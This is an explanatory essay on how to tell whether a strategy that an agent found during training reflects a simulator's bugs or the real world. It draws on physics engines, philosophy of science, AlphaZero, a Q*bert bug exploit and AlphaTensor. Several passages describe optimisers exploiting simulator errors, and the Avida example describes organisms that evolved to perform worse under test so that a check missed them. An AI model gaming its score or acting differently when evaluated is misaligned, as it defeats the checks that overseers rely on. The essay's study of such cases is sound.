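# Telling discoveries about a simulator from discoveries about the world in simulation-trained agents

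## How agents learn in simulators and what their findings can be about

A simulator is a computer program that calculates how a situation changes when an agent acts in it. Engineers use simulators to train agents. A virtual robot, for example, tries to walk, fly or grasp something many times, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually improves. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and it sometimes surprises the engineers, as when a simulated leg arrives at a gait none of them had considered. Some of these strategies work just as well on a physical machine, but others fail there because they depend on something the simulator gets wrong. Telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of what the simulator computes and how the agent learns from it.

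### What a simulator computes

For robots, the simulator is usually a physics engine, a program that simulates moving bodies in small time steps. The engine stores a state, mainly the position and velocity of every joint, and uses it with the current motor commands to compute the state one step later. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a new engine of this kind, divides this computation into collision detection (which bodies touch, and where), contact resolution (how hard they push on each other) and time integration (where everything is one step later).

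MuJoCo's *Computation*, the mathematical chapter in the manual of an engine popular in machine learning research, gives the law of motion behind these stages:

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

Here $M$ is the robot's inertia, $\dot{v}$ the acceleration of its joints, $c$ the effect of gravity and rotation, and $\tau$ the force from motors, springs and outside pushes. In the last term, $J^{\top}$ converts the forces $f$ from contacts and other constraints into forces on the joints. Everything except $f$ is fairly routine.

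The engine's contact model supplies the contact forces. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) defines it as a mathematical relationship between the relative position and velocity of two bodies and the force between them. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual models to three laws. The ground can push a foot but never pull it, and it stops pushing once the foot lifts off. Friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the pressing force. When the foot slides, friction opposes the motion. These laws are hard to solve together because the contact force changes abruptly as a foot sticks, slips or lifts off, so most engines relax one law or another.

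People disagree about how much this matters. Le Lidec and colleagues hold that the strict laws, though still hypotheses, are arguably better than their softened versions, and they report that some common shortcuts make simulations match physical robots much less closely. MuJoCo's developers defend their softened model because all real materials deform a little, so a model that allows some give can be more realistic than one with perfectly hard surfaces. Whichever view is right, an engine's developers choose its model partly for speed.

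Integration also involves a choice of rule. A standard rule adds acceleration times the step length $h$ to the old velocity, then adds the new velocity times $h$ to the old position. Real motion is continuous, so each step introduces a small error, and those errors can add up. MuJoCo's manual describes a complicated pendulum that, with the same equations of motion, quickly goes out of control under two of the engine's integration rules, loses energy under a third, and conserves energy well under a fourth.

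### Learning from a score

The rule by which an agent turns observations into actions is its policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning the program pays out a reward at each step, for instance a point for every centimetre forward. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

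$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The training algorithm tries actions, records what reward followed, and changes the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

Evolutionary search is cruder. It keeps a population of policies, scores each one, discards the poor ones and copies the good ones with random changes. *Evolutionary robotics* explains that the search supplies a description of a controller and receives a fitness value, which might be just the robot's final distance from the exit of a maze.

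Neither method has any information about why a policy scored well, so it treats a gain from good balance the same as a gain from a programming error. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, observe that optimisation tends to push simulators to their limits and overuse their bugs; in their field, simulated robots commonly fly apart at the joints because this moves the main body at high speed. An engineer would reject such a result at a glance, but the search will not unless the score penalises it.

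Training on physical robots would avoid the problem, but it is slow and laborious. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment with a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. Evolving the ability to drive around without collisions took 65 hours, at 39 minutes for each of 100 generations, and harder behaviours might need thousands or millions of generations. Batteries also run down, someone must return the robot to its starting place, and machines break. Reinforcement learning is no less demanding, requiring billions of calls to the simulator according to Le Lidec and colleagues. Current engines can do this by running thousands of virtual robots at once on graphics processors, and a virtual robot that falls over needs no repair.

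### Transfer and the reality gap

A simulator's target system is the real robot, device or environment it is meant to represent. Running a simulator-trained policy on the target system is called transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training. Aljalbout and colleagues point to transferred policies that beat human champions at drone racing. They also warn that a policy can succeed in simulation because of modelling errors, in which case transfer may endanger the robot and anyone near it.

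The reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs on the target system. As a formula, it is the absolute difference between two expected scores:

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Usage varies. Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, such as differences in friction, sensor noise, motor delay or battery voltage. The distinction is useful because a simulator may be wrong about many things that a given policy never depends on, in which case the policy performs much the same in simulation and reality.

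A small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, however. A policy that falls over immediately both in the simulator and on the robot has a gap close to zero. Jakobi instead counts a controller as having crossed the reality gap if it performs the task it was evolved to do on the real robot. A robot that avoids obstacles in a cluttered room passes this test, even if its path differs from the simulated one. He admits that the judgement can be somewhat subjective. Still, his test is often more useful for finding out whether a strategy works, and the simulator and robot scores can then show how much performance the policy lost in the transfer.

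### Three claims from one result

When an agent finds something unexpected, the same result can support a claim about the program, the mathematical model behind it, or the target system.

An engineer simulates a hopping leg with a heavy body, a light foot, a spring between them and a motor that can compress the spring. The score is the average height of the hops. After training, the leg sets its spring vibrating as it leaves the ground, lets it vibrate throughout the flight, and lands just as the spring is compressed, so that the release throws the body upward. With this odd gait, it hops twice as high as it did with an ordinary one.

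The claim about the program is that this software, with these settings, gives this gait a high score. Rerunning the saved policy is enough to check it, but the claim is narrow. According to MuJoCo's manual, exact repetition is guaranteed only within one version of the engine on one type of computer, and contacts amplify even tiny numerical differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes more generally that changing the programming language or compiler (the tool that turns code into machine instructions) often changes the result.

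The claim about the model is that the equations themselves imply the high hops. Suppose that the spring vibrates at $\omega = 100$ radians per second, that the equations include no damping, and that the program uses the simplest integration rule, explicit Euler, which updates position with the old velocity. (MuJoCo's manual describes this rule for teaching purposes, but the engine does not offer it.) With $x$ for the stretch of the spring and $v$ for its rate of change, one step gives

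$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy of the vibration is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. When we substitute the new values, the cross terms cancel, and the energy after the step is $1 + \omega^2 h^2$ times what it was before. With a step of one millisecond that factor is 1.01. A flight of 0.2 seconds contains 200 steps, and $1.01^{200}$ is about 7.3, so the spring lands with about seven times the energy it had at take-off. With steps a tenth as long, the gain over the same flight drops to 22%, and with steps a hundredth as long, to 2%. In the exact solution of the equations the energy stays constant, so the extra height comes from the time step.

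Suppose instead that the engineer switches to an accurate integration rule and the gait still produces higher hops. Because the equations contain no damping, a spring that starts to vibrate at take-off keeps all its energy until landing, and the leg can carry that energy into the next hop. This time the model does imply the result. But a physical spring loses energy as heat and shakes the frame it is bolted to, so in a built leg the vibration may have died away before the foot comes down. If so, the claim about the target system, that real legs of this design hop higher this way, is false. If the engineer builds the leg and it does hop higher, all three claims hold.

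Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, give an accounting of error that fits these cases, although they developed it for simulations of continuous fields such as the atmosphere. They split the total error of a simulation into four parts:

$$E_{\text{sim}} = E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4$$

$E_1$ is numerical error, such as the energy gain from the coarse time step. $E_2$ is error from faulty algorithms and programming mistakes. $E_3$ is error in the model, such as the missing damping, and $E_4$ is error in the measurements of the real system. Verification checks the program against the model and deals with $E_1$ and $E_2$. Validation checks the model against experiment and deals with $E_3$.

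The parts can have opposite signs and cancel. A program that adds energy by mistake might match a physical leg quite closely if the model also leaves out some real source of energy. The claims about the program and the target system would then be true, and the claim about the model would be false. Agreement with a physical trial is strong evidence that a strategy works, but weaker evidence about why it works. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Pronskikh argues in *Computer Modeling and Simulation* that in complex simulations it can be impossible to tell whether a coding error or an inadequate model caused it.

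An exploit is a strategy that scores well in a simulator because of an error or omission that the target system does not share. The vibrating gait is an exploit if it depends on the coarse time step, or if it depends on the missing damping and fails on the built leg. In both cases it is a true finding about how the software behaves, and whoever maintains the software would want to know about it. But it would be a mistake to report it as a finding about legs.

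### Jakobi's two conditions for transfer

Some policies transfer to the real world even though every simulator contains errors. To explain this, Jakobi starts from the fact that a simulation can model only some features of the real world, and can model those only inaccurately.

The builder of a simulation picks a set of real interactions between robot and environment to model, for example how the wheels respond to motor signals. Jakobi calls this the base set, and he calls the features of the simulation that correspond to it base set aspects. But the program also has to produce values for things the robot can encounter that the builder never meant to model. The builder sets these values arbitrarily, often without noticing. Jakobi calls the resulting features implementation aspects. They have no basis in reality, but a controller can come to depend on them.

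One of his examples is a sensor that returns values between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. If the builder knows only that range, the program still has to return particular numbers, perhaps always 7 or perhaps a random spread. The range is a base set aspect and the pattern of values inside it is an implementation aspect, so a controller that relies on always reading 7 has learned a fact about the code.

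Jakobi then states two conditions that together suffice for transfer. The controller must be base set exclusive, meaning that its behaviour relies only on base set aspects. It must also be base set robust, meaning that it still does its task despite the inaccuracy of those aspects. Controllers that constantly correct themselves using feedback tend to tolerate inaccuracy well, but some tasks are easy enough that even a crude approach works. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect will probably fail on the robot, though it may succeed if that aspect's arbitrary value happens to be right.

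The vibrating leg can fail either condition. If it uses energy introduced by the integration rule, it relies on an implementation aspect. If it needs a spring without damping, it relies on something that belongs in the base set, since real legs have springs, but it cannot tolerate the error in how the program represents that spring. A better integration rule helps only with the first fault, and a measured damping value helps only with the second. Jakobi later proposed a training method that uses random variation to force controllers to meet both conditions.

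On this account, a simulator is accurate or inaccurate for a particular behaviour. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report results from their own four-legged robot that fit this well. When they transferred the gait with the best simulated score, its fitness on the robot differed from the simulated value by more than 100%. The difference was under 10% for high-scoring gaits evolved with a method that also predicts how well each gait will transfer. They conclude that current physics engines can be surprisingly accurate for some behaviours. A simulator's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to any single finding, and the top-scoring strategy may be the one for which the simulator is least accurate.

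An investigator judging such a finding can start with the narrowest claim and work outward. The first step is to decide what a simulated result can be evidence for, and whether the simulator represents a target system or is itself the thing under study, as a computer game might be. Using only the original simulator, the investigator can then look for signs that the strategy depends on an error, and allow for how many candidates the search tried before selecting this one. If the strategy survives, the investigator should test it in varied versions of the simulator, then in a different simulator, and only then on the target system, where trials are the most expensive and can cause damage. If the trial fails, the investigator has to find out which part of the simulation was at fault. If it succeeds, the investigator still has to decide whether a working strategy counts as a discovery, and for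 whom it is new.

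## What a simulated result can be evidence for

The engineer who simulated the hopping leg chose the time step and left out the spring's damping, and the vibrating gait followed from those choices. The result was in one sense already in the program before training began, but the engineer had no idea that the leg could hop this way. Since the early 2000s, philosophers of science have argued about whether a simulation can show anything its makers did not put into it, usually by comparing simulations with experiments. Their answers bear on how much an engineer who finds a surprising strategy in simulation may claim about real machines before building one.

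### Surprise and confoundment

*Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares the mathematical models of economics with laboratory experiments. In both, a researcher sets up a small system, lets it run and may be surprised by the outcome. Morgan argues that only an experiment can also confound the researcher, meaning that it produces a surprising result that the theory at hand cannot explain.

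One of her examples is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave each participant a card with a limit price for buying or selling, based on a standard model of supply and demand, and let them bargain. The average price was lower than the model predicted and the number of sales was higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. He could learn this only because the participants were free to trade at other prices. If his rules had forced them to behave as the model said, the class would have reached equilibrium and he would have learned nothing about the theory.

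A mathematical model has no participants who can depart from it. The economist who built it set all its constraints and can in principle use the model to explain even a very unexpected result.

Morgan's argument depends on whether the thing under study has room to behave unexpectedly. A trained agent has some of that room, as Chamberlin's participants did, because nobody scripts it and it may arrive at a strategy that no engineer would have tried. But while the simulated leg can try any sequence of motor commands, the code fixes how the spring, the floor and the body respond to each of them. An engineer who wants to know how real springs behave therefore can't find out from this simulation, because the code over-constrains the spring.

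Morgan also describes how economists come to accept an odd result, such as people cooperating in a game where selfishness pays better. They first suspect the design of the experiment and try to make the behaviour go away. If it persists with many subjects and in slightly different designs, they start treating it as a real pattern that needs explaining. An engineer can test a strange gait in the same way, but its persistence is weaker evidence, because if every version of the simulator leaves out damping, the gait may appear in all of them and still fail on a built leg.

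### Simulations as arguments

The philosopher Claus Beisbart turns Morgan's point into a claim about logic. In *Are computer simulations experiments?* (2017), which draws on his earlier work, some of it with John Norton, he treats a simulation as a deductive argument. The premises describe the starting state and the rules of change, and the conclusion describes the later states. For the hopping leg, the premises include the masses, the stiffness of the spring, the trained policy, the integration rule and the length of the time step, and the conclusion is the height of the hop. As long as the computer works properly, the conclusion must follow from the premises.

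Beisbart calls a result over-controlled if the assumptions needed to set up the study already imply it. He illustrates this with the Michelson–Morley experiment of the 1880s, which looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that many physicists then believed in. Michelson and Morley needed a good deal of theory to interpret their data, but none of it determined the data in advance. Anyone simulating the experiment instead would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the Earth moves relative to the ether or that it does not, and the result would follow from that assumption. Beisbart concludes that a simulation cannot by itself refute the assumptions it contains. It can count against other assumptions, but only if there is independent support for its model.

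Training involves a lot of chance, but the program still determines what its consequences are, and chance affects only which of them come to light. Beisbart and Norton considered an objection based on the random numbers used in Monte Carlo simulations. They reply that researchers care about features of the output that do not vary much with the particular numbers drawn, and that the model does imply those features. This reply fits training less well, because luck can decide whether a run finds the vibrating gait at all. But once a run has found it, the engineer can save the policy and run it again without further search, and the height of its hops follows from the code.

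Beisbart argues that it matters whether a simulation's result follows from its assumptions, even if nobody could work out the result by hand. Scientists believe the output because they trust what went into the simulation, and on Beisbart's account this makes sense only if the output follows from the input.

This trust can still fail, because a valid argument with a false premise may have a false conclusion. Suppose the engineer has replaced the faulty integration rule but still leaves out damping. If the spring in a built leg loses half of its vibrational energy every 0.05 seconds, only a sixteenth is left after a flight of 0.2 seconds, and the gait is useless. If it takes a full second to lose half, 87% is left, and the gait may work well. Either way, the simulation has shown that if a leg's spring has almost no damping, letting it vibrate through the flight makes the next hop higher. This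 is true and new to the engineer, who now also knows to measure the damping in the built leg.

By Beisbart's account, Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, holds that a simulation study really is an experiment, performed on a programmed computer. Beisbart objects that most scientists who run simulations observe nothing about the computer. They may send a job to a network without learning which machine ran it, and they read the number 1.2 on a printout as the surface temperature of a star, without thinking about the circuits that produced it. He allows for exceptions, such as programs run to check how accurately a computer calculates. A training run that turns up an exploit resembles those exceptions, since the search has in effect tested the integration rule.

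### Consequences that nobody knew

Even if a simulation is an argument, surprise at its result need not be the reader's fault. French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, trace the opposite view to Wittgenstein, who wrote of surprising proofs, "If you are surprised, then you have not understood it yet." They also discuss a 2000 paper by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock, who call simulations opaque thought experiments. A thought experiment has to be simple enough to follow in one's head, while a simulation also draws out the consequences of assumptions but takes so many connected steps that nobody can see how the result came about.

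French and Murphy think the dismissive view misses much of the value of such surprises. Einstein's derivation of $E = mc^2$ was only three pages long, so its length can hardly explain why people found it surprising. Physicists already knew of some relation between mass and energy, and the surprise may have come from seeing it tied to general principles about space and time.

Galileo found a serious problem with Aristotle's theory of falling bodies without making any new observation. According to Aristotle's theory, heavier things fall faster. If someone ties a light ball to a heavy one, the pair should then fall faster than the heavy ball alone because it weighs more, but also slower because the light ball holds it back.

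French and Murphy say that whether Galileo's argument confounded the Aristotelians, in Morgan's sense, depends on what counts as the theory at hand. Aristotle's law of fall cannot explain its own refutation, but the argument as a whole explains it completely. They take this as a sign that the line between surprise and confoundment is less firm than Morgan made it. They still accept that experiments produce new empirical results and that thought experiments and simulations do not.

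Surprises of this kind can come from combining things people already know separately. Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, calls an investigation potentially productive of surprise if its results can conflict with expectations about a wide range of subjects. He finds two sources of surprise: experiments, which bring theoretical ideas into contact with new observations, and simulations, which spell out and join different parts of existing knowledge.

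One of his cases, which French and Murphy also mention, is a simulation of how sauropods (giant long-necked dinosaurs) walked. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much, but its muscles are only about four times as strong, because their force depends on their cross-section. Someone can know this and the anatomy of a sauropod without knowing what gait would result. The simulated gait was unexpected and made the researchers reconsider how they explained the animals' movement. Training a robot in a physics engine combines knowledge in a similar way. The masses, motor limits and contact laws may come from different people, none of whom has worked out what a body that obeys all of them can do.

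Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, gives an especially clear example of researchers not knowing what their own simulation would do. In the program Avida, small pieces of self-copying code, called digital organisms, compete for a computer's resources. A group of researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed any organism whose mutation had improved it. The population kept adapting anyway. Organisms had evolved to perform worse when they received the inputs used in the test, so the test did not identify them. The result followed entirely from the program and the researchers' own procedure, but it is hard to argue that they knew it beforehand. Parke adds more ordinary reasons for such ignorance: a large team may have written the program, or its author may have used a high-level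 language without understanding all the details underneath.

Parke separates unexpected behaviour of this sort from the discovery of a hidden mechanism. Barbara McClintock's work on maize revealed that genes can move around on a chromosome, an ability they had all along and that no one had put there. Parke argues that simulations can contain hidden mechanisms too, at least on a large scale. In Sugarscape, a model in which simple agents look for sugar on a grid, a few local rules are enough to produce migration patterns and unequal wealth. But she accepts that researchers who study material systems are much better placed to find mechanisms at the level of molecules, atoms or individuals. On that account, a search in a physics engine is unlikely to find an unexpected property of steel, though it might find an unexpected use for a spring.

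### Whether the material matters

Morgan's second argument for experiments is that they share their material with the world. Chamberlin's participants were people, like the buyers and sellers in a real market, whereas an economic model consists of mathematics. She holds that this shared material makes it safer to reason from the laboratory to the world.

Parker and the philosopher Eric Winsberg dispute this. According to Roush's (2017) summary in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, they argue that experimenters and simulators both need reasons to think that what they studied resembles what they want to know about, and that the strength of those reasons depends on the case. A good weather simulation can be more reliable than any experiment meteorologists can do on a physical model of the weather. Nor does sharing a material guarantee the same behaviour, since two springs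 of the same steel vibrate at different rates if one is thicker.

Parke makes a related point with a single physical experiment. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's group has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria in flasks. Three of them evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than before, and researchers inferred that the same might happen in natural populations of closely related bacteria, an inference that relies partly on that kinship. The group also found that cell size rose in sudden steps and suggested that a similar process could explain bursts of change in the fossil record. That comparison depended on conditions such as a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, and hardly at all on what the fossil organisms were made of.

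If shared material does not justify trust in a simulation, the way it is built and tested may. In Winsberg's account, as Roush presents it, programmers supplement the theory with approximations, analogies and pieces of older code, then compare the output with known results. When a prediction fails, they usually revise the program rather than the theory. They also debug it much as an experimenter adjusts an apparatus until it measures what it should. This account fits physics engines well. MuJoCo's softened contacts can deserve trust because they reproduce measured motions, even if nobody believes that the equations exactly describe contact between a foot and a floor. But a good record on ordinary hopping is weak evidence about the vibrating gait, which depends on how a spring oscillates in mid-air.

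### What the experimenter need not know

Roush agrees with Parker and Winsberg that material similarity is irrelevant, but she still thinks experiments have an advantage. She limits her claim to definite questions about the actual world, and she compares an experiment and a simulation by people with equal skill and the same background knowledge. Her example is from around 1909, when Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at gold foil a few atoms thick. Physicists knew that atoms contained positive charge but not how it was distributed. The atoms in the foil had the actual distribution even though physicists didn't know it, and some particles came almost straight back.

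Someone simulating the experiment with the knowledge of that time would have had to write a distribution of charge into the program. Charge spread evenly through the atom would give one scattering pattern, and charge packed into a nucleus would give another. The programmer could compute both and still not know which pattern gold produces. Roush concludes that when unknown factors help determine the answer, someone simulating an experiment always needs more background knowledge than someone performing it.

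For the hopping leg, damping is one such factor. A built leg loses energy whether or not anyone has measured the loss, but the simulated leg loses only what the engineer has included. Roush grants that a simulation could be just as good as a trial if the engineer already knew every factor that matters. Even then, a trial would be a useful check on whether the engineer did know them all.

An experiment on one leg also has to support a claim about other legs. Roush bases this inference on the legs belonging to a suitable kind, instead of on their being made of the same material. All gold atoms have the same internal properties (apart from differences between isotopes), including any that physicists have yet to discover, which is why a piece of foil could stand for gold in general. Manufactured things can form such kinds too. A road test of a few tyres tells us about other tyres of the same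 model because the factory makes them all alike, even if the recipe for the rubber is secret. By the same reasoning, a trial on one leg from a production line supports a claim about the rest of the line, while a trial on a hand-built prototype supports less.

### What would count as a discovery about legs

Suppose again that the engineer has corrected the integration rule and the vibrating gait still doubles the height of the simulated hops. These writers could all agree that the engineer has learned something about the model, but they would ask for different things before calling the result a discovery about real legs.

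Morgan would want a built leg, since only a physical leg could behave in a way the equations do not allow. Beisbart could accept a conclusion about real legs without building one if its premises, including those about damping, have independent support. He and Norton would still call this an inference and reserve "discovery" for experiments. Roush would prefer a physical trial if an unknown factor affects the height of the hop.

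According to Parker, Winsberg and Parke, what a simulated result can be evidence for depends on how well the simulator has done on similar problems and how much engineers already know about the physics involved. In Parke's example of a favourable case, chemists know enough about bonding to calculate how replacing one atom will change the angles in a familiar molecule, and she thinks an experiment would not put them in a better position. Few engineers know the physics of a new leg with a ringing spring that well.

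Currie, like French and Murphy, relies less on a trial to judge whether a simulation has taught anyone something. If the gait overturned what engineers generally expect of springs in legs, it would be valuable even before anyone built such a leg. That judgement is about the investigation's value and leaves open whether real legs hop higher. Agreement with a separately written simulator might help answer that, while who deserves the credit is a separate question.

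The permissive writers have the stronger argument about novelty, because programs have consequences that their programmers do not know, and a search can find them. But their examples do not show a simulation correcting a false assumption about the outside world without outside evidence. In the Avida case, the researchers were wrong about their own program, and they were observing that program directly. An engineer who uses a simulation to make a claim about a physical leg is not observing the leg. The most useful response to a surprising gait is to list the assumptions it depends on and find out which of them anyone has checked by measurement.

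### The same dispute among roboticists

Roboticists have had a version of this argument for more than thirty years, though they have focused more on wasted effort than on logic. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like walking robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that researchers who did not regularly test their work on physical robots would spend their time on problems that never arise there. He also thought it almost certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave very differently from simulated ones.

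This was too pessimistic as a general forecast, because drones trained in simulation have since beaten human champions in real races. But his reasoning resembles Roush's. A real sensor's behaviour depends on many things that a programmer has not measured but the robot still encounters.

In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticises the use of substitutes for real robot data in training large models, including simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. He compares these substitutes to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but does neither job very well. The people who build a substitute have to decide in advance how it should correspond to the robot, and the model can learn from it only the behaviours for which that correspondence holds. Levine expects the problem to grow as models improve,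 because a more capable model is better at distinguishing the substitute from the real thing and so transfers less between them. He thinks such data can supplement real experience but not replace it.

Levine asks what a robot should learn from, while the philosophers ask what a result can prove. Both questions apply when an agent finds a strategy while training in a simulator, because the strategy may rely on what Jakobi calls implementation aspects. Brooks and Levine both give a reason to try such a strategy on the robot before describing it as something robots can do, but neither gives a reason to discard it.

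## Deciding whether the simulator is the domain or a model of it

Brooks and Levine wrote about robots, and an engineer can always test a robot's strategy outside the program. Chess differs because the program and the players follow the same rules, so if the program computes that a sequence of moves ends in checkmate, the same sequence ends in checkmate on a wooden board. Beisbart points out that a simulation only draws out its own assumptions, but this is no drawback in chess, because the consequences of the rules are what players want to know.

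Before testing a surprising strategy, then, an investigator has to decide whether the simulator is the domain in which people will use the strategy or a model of some other domain. Three questions usually settle it:

1. Are the rules stipulated or measured? People decided how a bishop moves, so a programmer can copy the rule exactly. Nobody decided how much energy a spring loses. An engineer has to measure that, and the program then contains an estimate.
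2. Will the people who use the strategy run the same code? A new version of a game may remove the feature that the strategy relies on.
3. What does the simulator still approximate? Even with exact rules, training often replaces opponents, hardware or people with something cheaper.

If the rules are set by definition, the code is the same and nothing is approximated, rerunning the saved policy is enough. If only the opponents were stand-ins, the investigator needs new opponents but can trust the rules. If the rules are measured from the world, the simulator is a model and the strategy has to go through the tests used for robots. The answers depend on the claim, so the same result can be exact for one purpose and approximate for another.

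### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned anything that the best human players did not know but could learn. Its moves are legal on a real board, so the hard part is getting the knowledge out of the network.

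They looked for concepts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each position. A concept is a list of weights $v$ that gives a higher total when applied to activations in which the concept is present. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and another that it judged worse, and solved

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

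Here $z_t^{+}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ are those after $t$ moves of the worse one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, sets most weights to zero, which makes $v$ more likely to capture one idea instead of a mixture.

Many such lists are useless or describe things grandmasters already know. The team therefore kept a concept only if seeing examples of it helped another AI agent play similar positions, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In two late layers of the network, AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of activations than grandmasters' games, which suggested that there was something new to find.

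In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues describe a position where White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

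Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and attempted puzzles again. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%.

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the smallest improvement was one puzzle. Some of the gain could come from the players getting used to the format. Schut and colleagues seem right to call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

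An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The rules in the program are exact, but AlphaZero's move is an estimate of the best one, because nobody has solved chess. The study is therefore direct evidence that grandmasters can learn to anticipate AlphaZero. Whether they also learned to play better chess is a separate question, which depends on how often AlphaZero is right in positions like these. Given how well it plays, it is probably right in most of them.

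### A million points in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tried a simple evolutionary method on eight Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play once, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best. In one of the games, Q\*bert, the player's character hops between platforms to complete each level before going on to the next.

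In one training run, the agent completed the first level and then began to hop around, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink and the score rose to almost a million points by the time limit, but the game did not advance to the second level. A rival evolutionary method's best average in the same tests was 12,775. Chrabaszcz and colleagues concluded that the agent had found a bug in the game, but they did not know what caused it.

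The trick was also unreliable. In 30 runs of the same network from slightly different starting conditions, 22 ended with a low score. The average over all 30 was about 263,000, which is typical of neither the runs where the bug appeared nor those where it didn't. Anyone with a finding like this should look at the individual runs before quoting a mean.

Q\*bert's programmers wrote its rules, including, by accident, this one. The game doesn't model any physical platforms, so the trick isn't the kind of exploit that worries a roboticist, although gamers would still call it an exploit. The points it earns are real for anyone playing the same code.

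Researchers run these games in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer. The trick may also work on an original console if the fault is in the game's own code, but it may not if the fault is in the emulator. The cause was unknown, so a claim about the original game would have required testing the trick on the console. A human player might still struggle to reproduce it, because the agent's software held each joystick action for four frames at a time and human timing is less regular.

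The same method found another strategy in Q\*bert that didn't rely on a bug. The agent waited until an enemy was right beside it and then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the agent kept doing it. A designer might want to remove both strategies, but a player who cares only about points could use either.

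However, researchers usually train agents on Atari games to compare learning methods rather than to get high scores in Q\*bert. For that purpose, the game stands in for a much wider range of tasks. Scoring a million points from blinking platforms is a true result about Q\*bert, but it is poor evidence that one method learns better than another.

### Algorithms: proof and measurement

Algorithms belong only partly with chess. Mathematics fixes what counts as a correct answer, but people usually also want an algorithm to be fast, and its speed depends on the physical machine that runs it.

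AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, presented, searches for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. An old trick with complex numbers gives an idea of how such savings work. The product of $a+bi$ and $c+di$ is $(ac-bd)+(ad+bc)i$, which seems to take four multiplications. But

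$$ad+bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$$

so the three products $ac$, $bd$ and $(a+b)(c+d)$ are enough. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, and it then holds for all numbers.

AlphaTensor's algorithms allow the same kind of check. Fawzi, in *Finding Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, represents the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices as a fixed three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, $T_n$, and an algorithm as a way of writing that table as a sum:

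$$T_n = \sum_{t} u^{(t)} \otimes v^{(t)} \otimes w^{(t)}$$

Each term combines three lists of numbers and uses one multiplication, so a sum with fewer terms gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. For $2 \times 2$ matrices, the table has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ entries. The ordinary method needs eight terms, and Volker Strassen found a sum with seven in 1969. To check such a sum, a mathematician adds up the terms and compares the result with all 64 entries. If they match, the algorithm works for every pair of $2 \times 2$ matrices, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed or whether the search succeeded by luck.

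Fewer multiplications do not always save time, because a computer also has to add numbers and move them in and out of memory. DeepMind therefore adapted AlphaTensor to look for algorithms that run fast on particular chips. ActuIA reports that the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than common ones on an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2. This speedup was measured on those chips and would have to be measured again on any other. Communications of the ACM called AlphaTensor a breakthrough but described its results as more theoretical than practical at that stage.

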